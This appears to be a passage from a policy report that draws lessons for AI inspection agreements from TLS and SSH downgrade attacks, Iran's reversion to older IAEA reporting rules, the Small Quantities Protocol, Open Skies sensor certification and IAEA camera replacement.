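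TLS 1.3 protects against downgrades by using the random number that the server sends during the handshake. In TLS 1.2, the server's signature covers this number but not the version or cipher suite. Bhargavan and colleagues, working with the designers of TLS 1.3, proposed that servers put their highest supported version into the number. The standard by Rescorla (2018), *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, uses a fixed marker instead. When a TLS 1.3 server agrees to use TLS 1.2, it must set the last eight bytes of the number to the letters "DOWNGRD" followed by the value 1. A client that supports TLS 1.3 ends the handshake if it finds the marker, because both sides could have used TLS 1.3. An attacker who erased the marker would invalidate the signature. Older clients treat the marker as part of an ordinary random number and continue as before.

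Bhargavan and colleagues prove that, with the marker, a client supporting a range of versions up to TLS 1.3 is as safe from downgrades as one talking to a server that supports only TLS 1.3. This holds only if both sides implement the marker, the server's key is uncompromised, and the connection uses Diffie-Hellman. *Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, a set of slides on the same work by Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues, excludes the older RSA key exchange, in which the server signs nothing. Implementations can also be faulty. A bug report to Mozilla describes a test in which a server failed to set the marker when it negotiated TLS 1.0 and 1.1.

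Patches of this kind can introduce new weaknesses. In an earlier defence, clients put the number of the newest version they supported inside the secret they encrypted with the server's RSA key. Many servers revealed whether the decrypted number matched the one in the client's opening message, and attackers could use those responses to decrypt other secrets.

### Terrapin and the limits of the SSH theorem

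SSH had come out best of the four protocols, but in December 2023 Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk found a downgrade attack on it. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) showed that an attacker between client and server could delete messages from the start of the encrypted connection without either side noticing.

To detect missing messages, each side of an SSH connection numbers the messages it sends and receives, and the count continues when encryption begins. Suppose the server sends three messages before that point. During the unencrypted handshake, the attacker inserts an extra message of a type that the client ignores, so the client counts four. The server's first encrypted message is number four, but the client expects number five. The attacker deletes number four, and the client accepts number five when it arrives.

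*Terrapin Attack*, the attack's website, describes deleting the message in which the server announces optional protocol extensions. The client then behaves as if the server had none, and the connection loses whatever security they would have added. The attack requires one of two kinds of encryption, but the researchers' scan found them so widely used that most real-world SSH sessions were vulnerable. According to the disclosure on Openwall (2023), the repair, called "strict kex", stops an attacker from adding unauthenticated messages to the handshake or carrying a false message count into the encrypted part of the connection.

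Terrapin doesn't contradict the theorem that Bhargavan and colleagues proved. Their model defines the mode as the algorithms chosen from the two lists, the user, and the two public keys, and the signatures protect all of these. The attacker leaves them unchanged and removes a feature that the parties settle later, in an extension message that the definition doesn't include. The signed hash covers only particular handshake messages, so the parties can't use it to detect the extra message that the attacker inserts.

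Slides from an IETF meeting list three other analyses of SSH from 2011 and 2016, then add, "So we all thought it was safe". A downgrade theorem covers only the features included in its definition of a mode. This suggests that an inspection agreement should include in its own definition settings that look secondary, such as how often a device reports or what happens to the data when the device loses power.

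### When the host understates what it can do

All of these repairs rely on what the parties report about themselves. A retrying client has to send the signal, and a server that could use a newer version has to set the marker. In SSH, each side has to list the algorithms it really supports. Honest parties do this because they want the strong mode and are guarding only against an outsider.

In an inspection, the host may want the weaker version, and even a perfect transcript can't reveal that the host left the newer one off its list. Suppose the host's monitoring devices can run versions 1, 2 and 3 of a reporting protocol, and the inspector accepts all three but prefers the newest. Nego, the negotiation function in Bhargavan and colleagues' definition, returns version 3 for the true configurations. If the host declares that its devices support only version 1, Nego returns version 1. The two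 sides then use the version Nego returns for the declared configurations, so by that definition no downgrade has taken place.

If the analyst instead treats the dishonest host as the attacker, then the attacker holds the host's long-term key, DP fails, and the definition gives the inspector no guarantee. Bhargavan and colleagues set out to protect two parties from a third, so their theorems can't simply be carried over to a treaty.

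An agreement's own wording can also remove the protection. If the agreement lets the host use any instrument on an approved list, Nego returns a set, as in the lenient reading of SIGMA-N, and a host that always chooses the weakest instrument complies fully.

Signed transcripts are still useful. A host that signed a statement in March that its devices could run version 3 will find it hard to claim in September that they can't, and the inspector can show both statements to other parties. The IKEv2 standard includes a weak form of this idea, which is that a device that supports IKEv2 but falls back to IKEv1 should log the fallback. Such records can expose a host that goes back to an old version, but they help little if the host never admitted to having the new version.

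### The weakest accepted version sets the error

Whitelisting works even if the other party lies about its configuration. Bhargavan and colleagues formalize it by saying that a party with configuration *cfg* is protected if Nego(*cfg*, *cfg′*) is a mode that authenticates securely for every configuration *cfg′* the other side could have, including any it might falsely declare.

The same reasoning gives a condition for replacing inspection tools, though this is an inference from key exchange, and Bhargavan and colleagues don't discuss inspections. Let *A* be the inspector's accepted set, counted in complete modes, and let ε(*m*) be the soundness error of mode *m*. A host that can declare any configuration can reach any mode in *A*. The soundness error of the whole regime is therefore

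max ε(*m*), taken over all *m* in *A*.

This corresponds to the minimum detection probability given earlier for a host that picks its own mode. Varying the choice doesn't help the host, because its chance of success is then a weighted average of the errors, which can't exceed the largest. To keep the host's chance of success below a target, the inspector must keep the error of every accepted mode below it. For this purpose, a new tool has replaced an old one only when the inspector no longer accepts evidence from the old one.

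It matters a great deal who makes the choice. Take three invented versions with soundness errors of 1 in 4, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000:

| Who chooses the version | Probability that a false claim passes |
|---|---|
| Host, from all three | 25% |
| Inspector, at random from all three | about 8.4% |
| Host, after the inspector drops the oldest | 0.1% |
| Inspector, always the newest | 0.0001% |

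The two rows in which the inspector chooses assume that the host has to comply. If the host can claim that its equipment doesn't support the newest version, and the inspector then accepts an older one, the host is again choosing the version and the 25% applies again.

The formula also assumes that a host gets one attempt per claim and that breaking one version doesn't help to break another. If the error is 1 in 1,000 and the host can retry without penalty, a false claim has a better than even chance of passing within 700 independent attempts. The DROWN attack showed that shared keys can violate the second assumption. If two generations of an inspection device share a signing key, breaking the old device could raise the soundness error of the new one, even after the inspector has stopped accepting the old version.

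The inspector therefore has to rely on its version floor for protection against the host. Its own software can enforce the floor by rejecting evidence that falls below it, without trusting what the host reports about its capabilities. Requiring a higher version number isn't enough, because a newer version can be weaker, and False Start's whitelist failed because it checked names but not key lengths. The floor has to exclude every mode whose soundness error is too high, including weak settings of a current version.

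Internet standards now rely more on minimum versions too, although they still assume honest endpoints. The IETF's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, published in July 2026 as a revision of Rescorla's standard, forbids negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026), published the same month, makes TLS 1.3 the minimum for any new protocol that uses TLS.

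An AI agreement with a floor would also need rules for a host that falls below it, because otherwise the inspector might receive no evidence.

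## Older reporting rules in nuclear safeguards: Iran and the Small Quantities Protocol

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades with states that stay on older rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that runs the inspections, can write a better rule but often needs each state's consent to apply it there. Iran accepted a stricter reporting rule and has twice gone back on it, and the IAEA told Iran it had no right to do so. Some smaller states still have an exemption that the IAEA has been trying to replace since 2005, and the agency eventually told them it could no longer vouch for them.

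### Two deadlines for reporting a new plant

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, agreeing to declare their nuclear material and facilities and to let the IAEA check them. Acton (2009) explains in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* that these agreements contain only general principles. The details are in separate Subsidiary Arrangements, which national parliaments don't ratify. One of these details, Code 3.1, sets when a state must report a new facility.

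The 1976 text of Code 3.1 requires a state to send design information for a facility "normally" no later than 180 days before the facility first receives nuclear material. This left the IAEA too little time to prepare inspections, so the agency rewrote the rule in the early 1990s. Under the modified Code 3.1, a state must send design information as soon as it decides to build a facility or to authorise construction, whichever comes first. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran to the agency's Board of Governors, adds that the state must send fuller information as the project moves through preliminary design, construction and commissioning.

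If a plant takes five years to build and receives nuclear material on the day it is finished, the modified text has inspectors informed at the start. Under the 1976 text, they may not hear about the plant until four and a half years later.

The older text also weakens the evidence inspectors get from other sources. A satellite photograph of a half-built enrichment plant that the state never reported is evidence of a violation under the modified text, but under the 1976 text the state can answer that its deadline hasn't arrived. A state that wanted a secret plant could build most of it, report it only if somebody found it, and claim to have followed the rule throughout.

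### Iran's first return to the 1976 text

Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in February 2003, shortly after the discovery of its secret enrichment plant at Natanz. It did so in the usual way, by exchanging letters with the IAEA. In March 2007, it told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified text and going back to the 180-day deadline.

Iran's 2007 decision affected more than the timing of reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) describes how Iran used it to withhold updated design information about a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. The reactor was a concern because its spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran also refused to supply the design of a reactor it planned at Darkhovin. Until August 2009, it cited the same decision when it barred inspectors from checking the Arak reactor against its declared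 design, although a different article of its safeguards agreement allows the IAEA to make such inspections.

In September 2009, Iran informed the IAEA of another enrichment plant under construction, at Fordow near Qom. President Ahmadinejad called the plant "perfectly legal". He had an argument under the 1976 text if the plant was still at least 180 days away from receiving nuclear material. The United States claimed that construction had begun before March 2007, while Iran was still applying the modified text. The IAEA asked Iran when it had decided to build the plant, but by November 2015 Iran still hadn't supplied all the information.

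The dispute over dates points to a weakness in the modified text. Its deadline depends on when a government made a decision, and governments can be vague about that date. Inspectors can hope to observe the event that sets the old deadline, which is the arrival of nuclear material. The modified text gives much earlier warning when a state obeys it, but a breach can be harder to date.

Acton argues that Iran broke its obligations regardless of when it decided to build Fordow. If it decided before March 2007, it broke a rule that it accepted at the time. If it decided later, the modified text still bound it, because Iran had no power to drop that text on its own.

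### Whether Iran could change the rule alone

The IAEA based its reply on Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which allows the two parties to extend or change the Subsidiary Arrangements by agreement. It told Iran in 2007 that neither side could modify the arrangements unilaterally and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them.

Iran answered that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the modified text. Acton counters that the Majlis had never ratified the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. Iran had also agreed to several later changes without asking parliament, for example as the Natanz plant grew and needed more safeguards.

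The IAEA's reading is much stronger than Iran's. If a text needed parliamentary ratification to bind Iran, the 1976 version of Code 3.1 would not have bound it either, and Iran would have had no older rule to go back to. The Majlis did ratify the safeguards agreement, including Article 39, so it had already approved the procedure by which Iran accepted the change in 2003.

The IAEA gained very little from winning the legal argument, however. In March 2009, its legal adviser described Iran's failure to provide design information as "inconsistent with" its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements, but found it difficult to conclude that this alone amounted to non-compliance with the safeguards agreement. A formal finding of non-compliance can lead to referral to the UN Security Council. In November 2009, the Board likewise called Iran's silence about Fordow "inconsistent with" the Subsidiary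 Arrangements and made no formal finding of non-compliance.

The IAEA had put an important rule in a technical annex, where it was easy to update, and then found that breaking the annex was treated as less serious than breaking the agreement. An AI agreement could face the same trade-off, although this is an inference from the nuclear case. Putting its technical rules in an annex that officials can revise by letter would let the rules keep up with the technology, but the main text would then have to make clear that breaching the annex breaches the agreement.

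The Security Council did take up Iran's case for other reasons. Its resolutions from 2006 to 2010 required Iran to apply the modified Code 3.1, among other things. Iran ignored most of these requirements. It handed over the Arak design information in February 2014 under an interim deal with six powers. In January 2016 it began applying the modified text again under the full nuclear deal of 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), in which the other parties suspended sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. Iran thus returned to the newer rule as part of a bargain, after several years of legal demands alone had failed.

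### The second halt and the 2015 nuclear deal

The United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the deal and would reimpose sanctions. In February 2021, Iran again stopped applying the modified Code 3.1, along with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

Iran gave a different justification this time. In a *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the IAEA circulated to its members, Iran says the modified text "does not constitute a safeguards obligation". It describes the text as one of several voluntary measures tied to the JCPOA, and says it ended those measures under paragraphs 26 and 36 of the deal after the other parties failed to meet their commitments.

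Part of this argument is sound. In paragraph 26, Iran states that it will treat renewed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "under this JCPOA in whole or in part". Paragraph 36 allows the same step if the deal's dispute procedure fails to resolve a complaint. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has accepted that Iran could stop performing commitments once sanctions had returned, but France, Germany and the UK did not accept that Iran had the right to reduce its compliance.

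But both paragraphs cover only commitments under the deal, and Iran had accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003, twelve years before the deal. Leaving the JCPOA would therefore return Iran to its position before 2015, still bound by the exchange of letters. Iran could avoid this only by arguing that its 2003 acceptance had ended in 2007, so that the rule applied again only because of the 2015 deal. That would require the 2007 reversion to have been valid, which Article 39 rules out, so the second argument fails for the same reason as the first.

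The negotiators nevertheless gave Iran an argument by repeating an existing duty in a deal that either side could stop performing. A host that has promised the same thing twice can present the conditional promise as the only one. A later AI deal that repeated an inspection duty from an earlier agreement could avoid this by stating that the earlier duty continues whatever happens to the deal.

### What the inspectors lost

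The effects of the second halt are clearest from February 2021 to June 2025, because inspectors were still working in Iran and war had not yet interrupted them. Iran told the IAEA in 2022 that it had no plan to build a new nuclear facility in the near future. In June 2023, its atomic energy organisation indicated on its website that it had chosen sites for new power reactors and a research reactor. In November, a vice-president spoke of excavation for one planned reactor "in the coming days". When the IAEA asked for design information, Iran said it would provide this "in due time".

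The IAEA's June 2026 report states that Iran's refusal has kept the agency from receiving early design information on any of these reactors, and that this significantly obstructs its ability to verify new facilities. Public announcements gave the agency some notice of the reactors, but a state has no reason to announce a plant it wants to hide.

Under the modified text, a state that sends no notice is claiming that it has not decided to build anything, which inspectors can later disprove. Under the 1976 text, the state could be building a plant and still owe no notice, as long as the plant is more than 180 days from receiving material. This limits what a version floor can do in a regime that relies on reporting. An inspector can refuse evidence in an outdated format, as a browser refuses an outdated key, but when a host reverts to an older reporting rule, the inspector may receive no document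 to refuse.

Iran responded to complaints about access by saying that it had been inspected thoroughly. Its Permanent Mission pointed out that in 2024 the IAEA carried out 493 inspections in Iran, out of 682 in all 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Iran also accounted for 144 of the group's 224 design verifications, in which inspectors compare a facility with its declared design. These figures concern facilities that Iran had already declared. Inspectors don't learn from visiting such sites, however often, that the state has decided to build somewhere else.

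### The position in 2026

The legal dispute has hardly changed since 2007. According to the IAEA's June 2026 report, Iran is the only state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and significant nuclear activities that doesn't apply the modified text. That month, the Board of the IAEA (2026) again stressed that applying it was a legal obligation and that Iran could not amend or suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. The Security Council's demands, which lapsed in January 2016 under the JCPOA, returned after France, Germany and the UK triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure in August 2025.

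In September 2026, the UK government complained in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, that Iran was still ignoring the rule while developing new facilities. The same month, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Board's June 2025 finding of non-compliance rests on Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations, so the referral was not delayed enforcement of Code 3.1.

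Since then, much larger gaps have overshadowed the reporting rule. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again from February 2026. By November 2026, inspectors had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Iran blames the attacks and continuing threats, and told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but insists that Iran cannot suspend the agreement.

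One of the gaps looks like a direct result of the 1976 deadline. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it intended to establish a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors cancelled a visit planned for the next day because the first attacks began. In November 2026, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, and was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026).

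Inspectors might well have known where the Isfahan plant was if Iran had provided design information earlier, but the IAEA doesn't make that connection. In discussing Code 3.1 in its June 2026 report, it gives only the planned reactors as examples of what it has missed, and it treats the Isfahan plant as a question of access after the attacks. The Board's resolutions of November 2025 and June 2026 repeat that Iran must apply the modified text, but don't name the plant. Iran had also offered to let inspectors examine the design at the site, so the attacks interrupted a visit that might have settled the matter.

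### An exemption that removed its own check

Iran adopted the newer rule and then stopped following it. A state can also keep an old version by not agreeing to a new one, as some states have done with the Small Quantities Protocol. The protocol is an addition to the safeguards agreement for states with little or no nuclear material, and it spares them most routine safeguards work.

The original text of the protocol suspends both the state's duty to send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out verification in the state. A state qualifies because it has very little material, but the exemption removes the inspectors' means of checking that this is still true.

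The IAEA's Board responded to this weakness in September 2005 by approving a revised text and new criteria for which states could have a protocol, but it could not rewrite agreements that states had already concluded. It therefore authorised the Director General to exchange letters with each state, and a state that didn't reply kept the old text.

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that on 30 June 2025, about twenty years after the revision, 86 states had a protocol based on the revised text and 13, or about one in eight, still had the original. In the preceding twelve months, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia had amended their protocols and Saudi Arabia had rescinded its protocol, which implies that 19 states had the original text a year earlier.

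Amending the protocol keeps a state on a lighter version of safeguards but closes the worst gaps. Rescinding it ends the exemption, so the comprehensive agreement applies in full. By rescinding its protocol, Saudi Arabia went straight from the weakest version to the standard one. Skipping the intermediate version is a useful option in a regime with several versions in use, because a host whose activities are growing may soon outgrow that version too.

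The IAEA had more control over newcomers. Timor-Leste's safeguards agreement entered into force during the year with the revised protocol, and the Board approved agreements for Equatorial Guinea and Somalia, also with the revised protocol. Like NIST's rule for legacy algorithms, this prevents new users from adopting the old version but does not affect those who already have it.

### Withholding the conclusion

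Every year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state from the evidence it has collected, and the strength of that conclusion depends on what the state has accepted:

| What the state has accepted | Strongest conclusion the IAEA can draw |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol | Declared material stayed in peaceful use, and there is no sign of undeclared material or activities |
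| Comprehensive agreement without Additional Protocol | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original Small Quantities Protocol | None |

The last row shows the IAEA's eventual response to the states that kept the old protocol. In its 2025 report, the IAEA gives two reasons for this response. The original text suspends both the initial report and the right to verify, so the agency has little basis for a credible conclusion. A long time has also passed since the Board offered the revised text in 2005.

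Only the first of these reasons concerns evidence, and it was just as true in 2005. An inspector who has no initial report and no right to visit learns nothing more as time passes. The IAEA's statement that it is "no longer" able to draw a conclusion implies that it used to draw one from the same thin evidence. The second reason shows that the change was also meant to end a grace period. In this report's terms, the exposure window opened no later than 2005, when the Board acted on the problem, and closed only when the IAEA stopped treating the old protocol as a sufficient basis for a finding.

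This remedy has two advantages over the IAEA's dispute with Iran. First, it needs nobody's consent. A state can refuse to exchange letters, but it cannot make the IAEA reach a favourable conclusion. This is as close to a version floor as a body without powers of compulsion can come. Second, the IAEA doesn't have to accuse anyone. It only has to state what its evidence can support, not show that a state is hiding material or even that it has broken a rule, since keeping the old protocol is lawful.

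Whether the remedy has changed what states do is less certain. A fall from 19 states to 13 in a year is fast for a process that had already run for two decades, and it is consistent with states wanting their conclusion back. But 13 states had still not changed, and the IAEA was also holding consultations in Geneva, New York and Vienna to encourage such changes, so persuasion may have played a part. The IAEA doesn't give the six states' reasons, so we can't tell how many changed because of the missing conclusion.

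The pressure is also likely to be uneven. A state that hopes to buy a reactor or nuclear fuel has reason to want a clean annual finding. A state with no nuclear plans may hardly notice losing it, and a state that was hiding something would give it up to keep inspectors out. The sanction therefore works best on states that have little to hide and something to gain from a good record, and it gives the IAEA no new information about the rest.

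It can still help indirectly, by getting honest states out of the group. Suppose exactly one of the 19 states was hiding material and would never change its protocol. With all 19 in the group, the chance that any given member was the one cheating would be about 5%. After six honest states had left, it would be about 8%, and if ten more left, it would be one in three. This suggests that an inspector should make upgrading easy for hosts with no reason to resist it, because each one that upgrades makes a continued refusal more informative. There is no evidence that any of the 13 states actually remaining in the group is hiding anything.

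The IAEA did not use this remedy when Iran returned to the old Code 3.1. Iran's Permanent Mission quotes the agency's finding for 2024 that declared material in 31 states, "including Iran", had remained in peaceful activities. By then, Iran had been ignoring the modified text for almost four years. The finding was defensible because it covered only material already declared, while the reporting rule concerns future plants. Iran could not have received the wider conclusion anyway, because it stopped applying the Additional Protocol on the same day it abandoned the modified text. Ending early notice of new plants therefore did not change the conclusion Iran received.

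## Replacing inspection equipment: Open Skies sensors and IAEA cameras

Cameras and radiation detectors raise a difficulty that a written rule like Code 3.1 does not, because both sides have to trust the same piece of equipment. For example, a full radiation measurement would show an inspector whether a container holds a real nuclear warhead, but it would also reveal the warhead's design. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes the usual solution, an information barrier, which is a detector that processes the secret data internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

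The inspector must be confident that the display reflects the true measurement and that the host has no hidden switch for turning a fail into a pass, which is established through authentication. The host must be confident that the device leaks no secrets, either by design or during a malfunction, which is established through certification. The two can conflict because the inspector may want to take the device apart after it has handled the host's secrets. According to Kütt and Glaser, thirty years of research had not produced an information barrier that satisfied both sides. AI inspections would also need both approvals, since Baker wants methods that verify chips without exposing their users' data.

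Every upgrade reopens both questions, because a new processor may contain a switch or a leak that the old one lacked, and the old test results don't carry over. A party that wants to keep the old instrument can almost always find something in the new one that needs checking, and an honest party may need to check it too.

### How Open Skies admits a new sensor

The Treaty on Open Skies came into force in 2002 and had 34 members by 2010. It lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military activity. The inspector is the state that conducts the flight, and the host is the state it photographs.

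The *Treaty On Open Skies*, published by the Government of Canada (2002), permits still cameras, video cameras, infrared scanners and imaging radar, provided that every member can buy them commercially. It limits the resolution of these sensors and leaves their design open. Cameras may not distinguish objects less than 30 centimetres apart, and the limit is 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar.

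A minimum altitude keeps still cameras and infrared scanners within the resolution limit. If a camera resolves 30 centimetres from two kilometres up, one twice as sharp has to stay above about four kilometres. A member can therefore adopt a better camera without gaining finer detail.

The treaty also sets a lower limit on sensor capability when the host exercises its right to supply the aircraft. The host must then fit sensors of every type at the maximum permitted capability, so it can't give the inspectors a poor camera. The side that did not supply the aircraft may examine it before the flight.

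A member that wants to replace a sensor must give 90 days' notice and submit the new one for certification, a joint test open to all members. The treaty's annexes, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, set out the procedure. Visiting experts get up to three eight-hour periods on the ground with access to the whole aircraft, and may take their own measurements. The aircraft then flies over targets painted with black and white bars, and the experts use the pictures to work out the lowest permitted altitude. Everyone who took part must agree on the report before the aircraft may make treaty flights.

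One participant can therefore block a new sensor, and these provisions don't require it to say why. But a host that bans a single flight must give all members a written explanation within seven days.

### From film to digital cameras

Members can update the Open Skies sensor rules without amending the treaty, but only by consensus, which made updates slow. In 2005, Open Skies still relied on black-and-white film and 1960s camera technology, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), a statement to members meeting there. The expert group on sensors had not functioned for more than seven years.

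The group restarted in February 2005, when its rules on video cameras, infrared scanners and recording media were all due to expire at the end of the year. The expiry dates put the rules back on the agenda, but members met the deadline only for recording media. They agreed on new rules for infrared in 2007 and for digital cameras in May 2010.

Part of the delay came from questions that digital cameras raised and film had not. Under the treaty, both sides can watch a sealed roll of film being opened and developed, and the host can get a copy. BITS (2019), a Berlin research centre on security policy, says the images are hard to dispute because they are shared. A digital camera needs software to turn its data into a picture, so the group had to write rules for processing, handling and erasing data. It heard from seven manufacturers and studied sample images from test flights before settling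 the rules.

The case against film was about cost and supply, and nobody in these discussions claimed that film pictures were easy to fake. Kodak had announced that two of the three films it made for the treaty would no longer be available. Even so, Simmons, who chaired the sensor group, told members in *Transition to the Digital Future* (2010) that most of them had no definite plan to switch, mainly because of the cost. A new camera also needs computers and installation work, and its minimum altitude may not suit the aircraft. As with the hash function SHA-256, agreeing on the new standard only began the transition.

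### The United States refuses a camera it had already approved

In February 2016, Russia announced plans to put a digital camera on its Tu-154 observation aircraft. Defense News (2018) reported that Pentagon officials and members of Congress had warned that this would give Russia an informational edge over the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that the camera had the same 30-centimetre resolution limit as film and introduced no new capabilities.

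The Center is right about sharpness, but its wider claim goes too far, because a limit on one property of an instrument doesn't stop an upgrade from changing others. The 2010 rules allowed colour cameras where film had been black and white, and The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) describes Russia's camera package as capable of infrared.

The State Department took a neutral position at the time. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, it told reporters that Russia could not use the sensor until every member had agreed, that film was becoming obsolete, and that the United States was buying its own digital sensor. A Russian official told the news site Russian Aviation that Russia had by then run about 300 tests over three years, and that 64 experts from 22 states attended the certification. Members approved the sensor for two Russian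 aircraft in 2016.

Russia then put the same camera on a newer aircraft, the Tu-214. Experts from 23 states examined it near Moscow in September 2018, and Reif (2018), in *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, describes what followed:

- On 11 September, the United States alone declined to sign the report. It gave no explanation. According to the head of the Russian agency responsible for the treaty, the US delegate cited "direct instructions from Washington".
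- On 18 September, Under Secretary of State Andrea Thompson told a Senate committee that the government "had to consult with some additional technical experts". She did not say what they had discussed or why they had not done so earlier.
- On 19 September, the United States told the other members that it would certify the aircraft. It signed on 24 September.

Russia called the refusal political. Steffan Watkins, a security analyst quoted by The Moscow Times (2018), saw "absolutely no technical or treaty-related reason" for it, because the camera was identical to the one already approved. This is strong evidence against an objection to the camera itself, but it doesn't quite rule out a good-faith refusal, because the treaty certifies each type of aircraft together with its sensors. An approved camera still needs a test on a new aircraft. A State Department official later claimed that an extensive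 review had confirmed that the aircraft and camera both met the treaty's requirements.

Other disputes between the two countries make a political motive more likely. The United States accused Russia of limiting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had restricted some Russian flights in return. A US defence act signed in August 2018 also set conditions on spending related to new Russian sensors. The War Zone interpreted the act as blocking funds to certify the Tu-214 in the budget year starting on 1 October, while The Moscow Times quoted a passage about infrared and radar sensors. The United States signed the Tu-214 certification one week before that budget year began.

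The refusal did little immediate damage, because a separate impasse had already stopped all treaty flights in 2018. In October, members agreed on flight quotas for 2019, and normal flights seemed likely to resume, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (2019). President Trump announced the US withdrawal on 21 May 2020, citing Russian violations, and it later took effect, according to the online encyclopedia entry *Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia left in 2021. The camera dispute was one of several, and members had settled it well before the treaty's two largest military powers left.

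### A new generation of IAEA cameras

The IAEA can replace its cameras without having all its members vote on each model, although it still needs access to the host's site. Its cameras record long operations, such as refuelling a reactor, so that inspectors don't have to stay for weeks. In the 2010s, the agency began introducing its Next Generation Surveillance System. *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)* (2014), an abstract for an IAEA symposium, reports that the system took more than five years to develop and had reached the field by October 2014. The IAEA expected it to replace all the older cameras by 2019.

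That plan implies that old and new cameras would be in service together for at least five years. Some of the new equipment was backwards compatible with the DCM-14, a camera module from the previous generation, which would have made a gradual changeover easier. According to the IAEA's magazine, the agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide. This total gives an idea of the scale of the task but is not a count of replacements. The 2019 date was a target, so it does not establish when the last old camera was removed.

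The new system authenticates its data so that the agency can detect altered pictures, and encrypts it so that outsiders can't view the host's plant. The sensors are electronically sealed and sit in housings that reveal tampering. Long-lasting batteries keep the cameras running without external power, which makes it harder for a host to disable one by cutting the power. The agency's purchasing rules also required third-party assessments.

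A host that knows where the old cameras still are can move material along a route that only they cover, even though it can't make a modern camera behave like an old one the way an attacker could make a browser fall back to SSL 3.0. This suggests putting at least one new camera on every route early in a changeover, though that is an inference, not a description of the IAEA's practice.

A host country can reopen its approval of inspection equipment when a damaged camera needs replacing. In June 2021, saboteurs attacked an Iranian workshop at Karaj that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and refused replacements until it had carried out an inspection, according to Al-Monitor (2021). The two sides did not reach an agreement until 15 December (Iran Watch, *IAEA and Iran Reach Agreement on Replacing Surveillance Cameras at Karaj Facility*,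 2021). Iran then examined the new cameras too, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021).

A state has good reason to examine foreign electronics in a plant that has just been sabotaged. But an Iranian news outlet quoted by The Jerusalem Post gave two reasons why Iran eventually let the IAEA install new cameras: "judicial and security checks" on the old ones were complete, and the IAEA had taken steps to condemn the attack. Only the checks were relevant to whether a camera was safe to install. The deal also came two weeks before a deadline set by the United States. Whatever Iran's motive, the IAEA went almost six months without replacing its cameras at the plant.

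### The case for a processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser propose building an information barrier from old parts instead. Their prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor.

They argue that such a chip is easier to trust because it is so limited that a hidden switch or software backdoor would be very hard to fit in, and because its makers could hardly have planted a flaw forty years ago to defeat an inspection device nobody had yet designed. The chip is also unusually well understood. Enthusiasts have photographed it in detail and reconstructed its full circuit, and others have built a working copy from individual transistors.

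The chip still has to be good enough for the job. The prototype checks a warhead against a template, which is a measurement of one that both sides accept as genuine. For instance, inspectors might supervise the random selection of a warhead from a missile. The detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and the computer sorts them by energy into twelve groups. If *T*ᵢ is the template's count in group *i* and *M*ᵢ is the count from the item under test, the computer calculates

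χ² = Σ (*M*ᵢ − *T*ᵢ)² / *T*ᵢ, summed over the twelve groups.

A group with 400 counts in the template and 440 in the test would add 40²/400, or 4, to the total. The item passes if the total stays below a threshold, which the parties would have to negotiate. Kütt and Glaser used 100 for illustration. They took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the two sets of scores were clearly separate. The detector performed about as well as a modern one. The experiment used laboratory sources, not warheads, so it shows that the old processor can do the calculation, but not that a host and an inspector would both accept the device.

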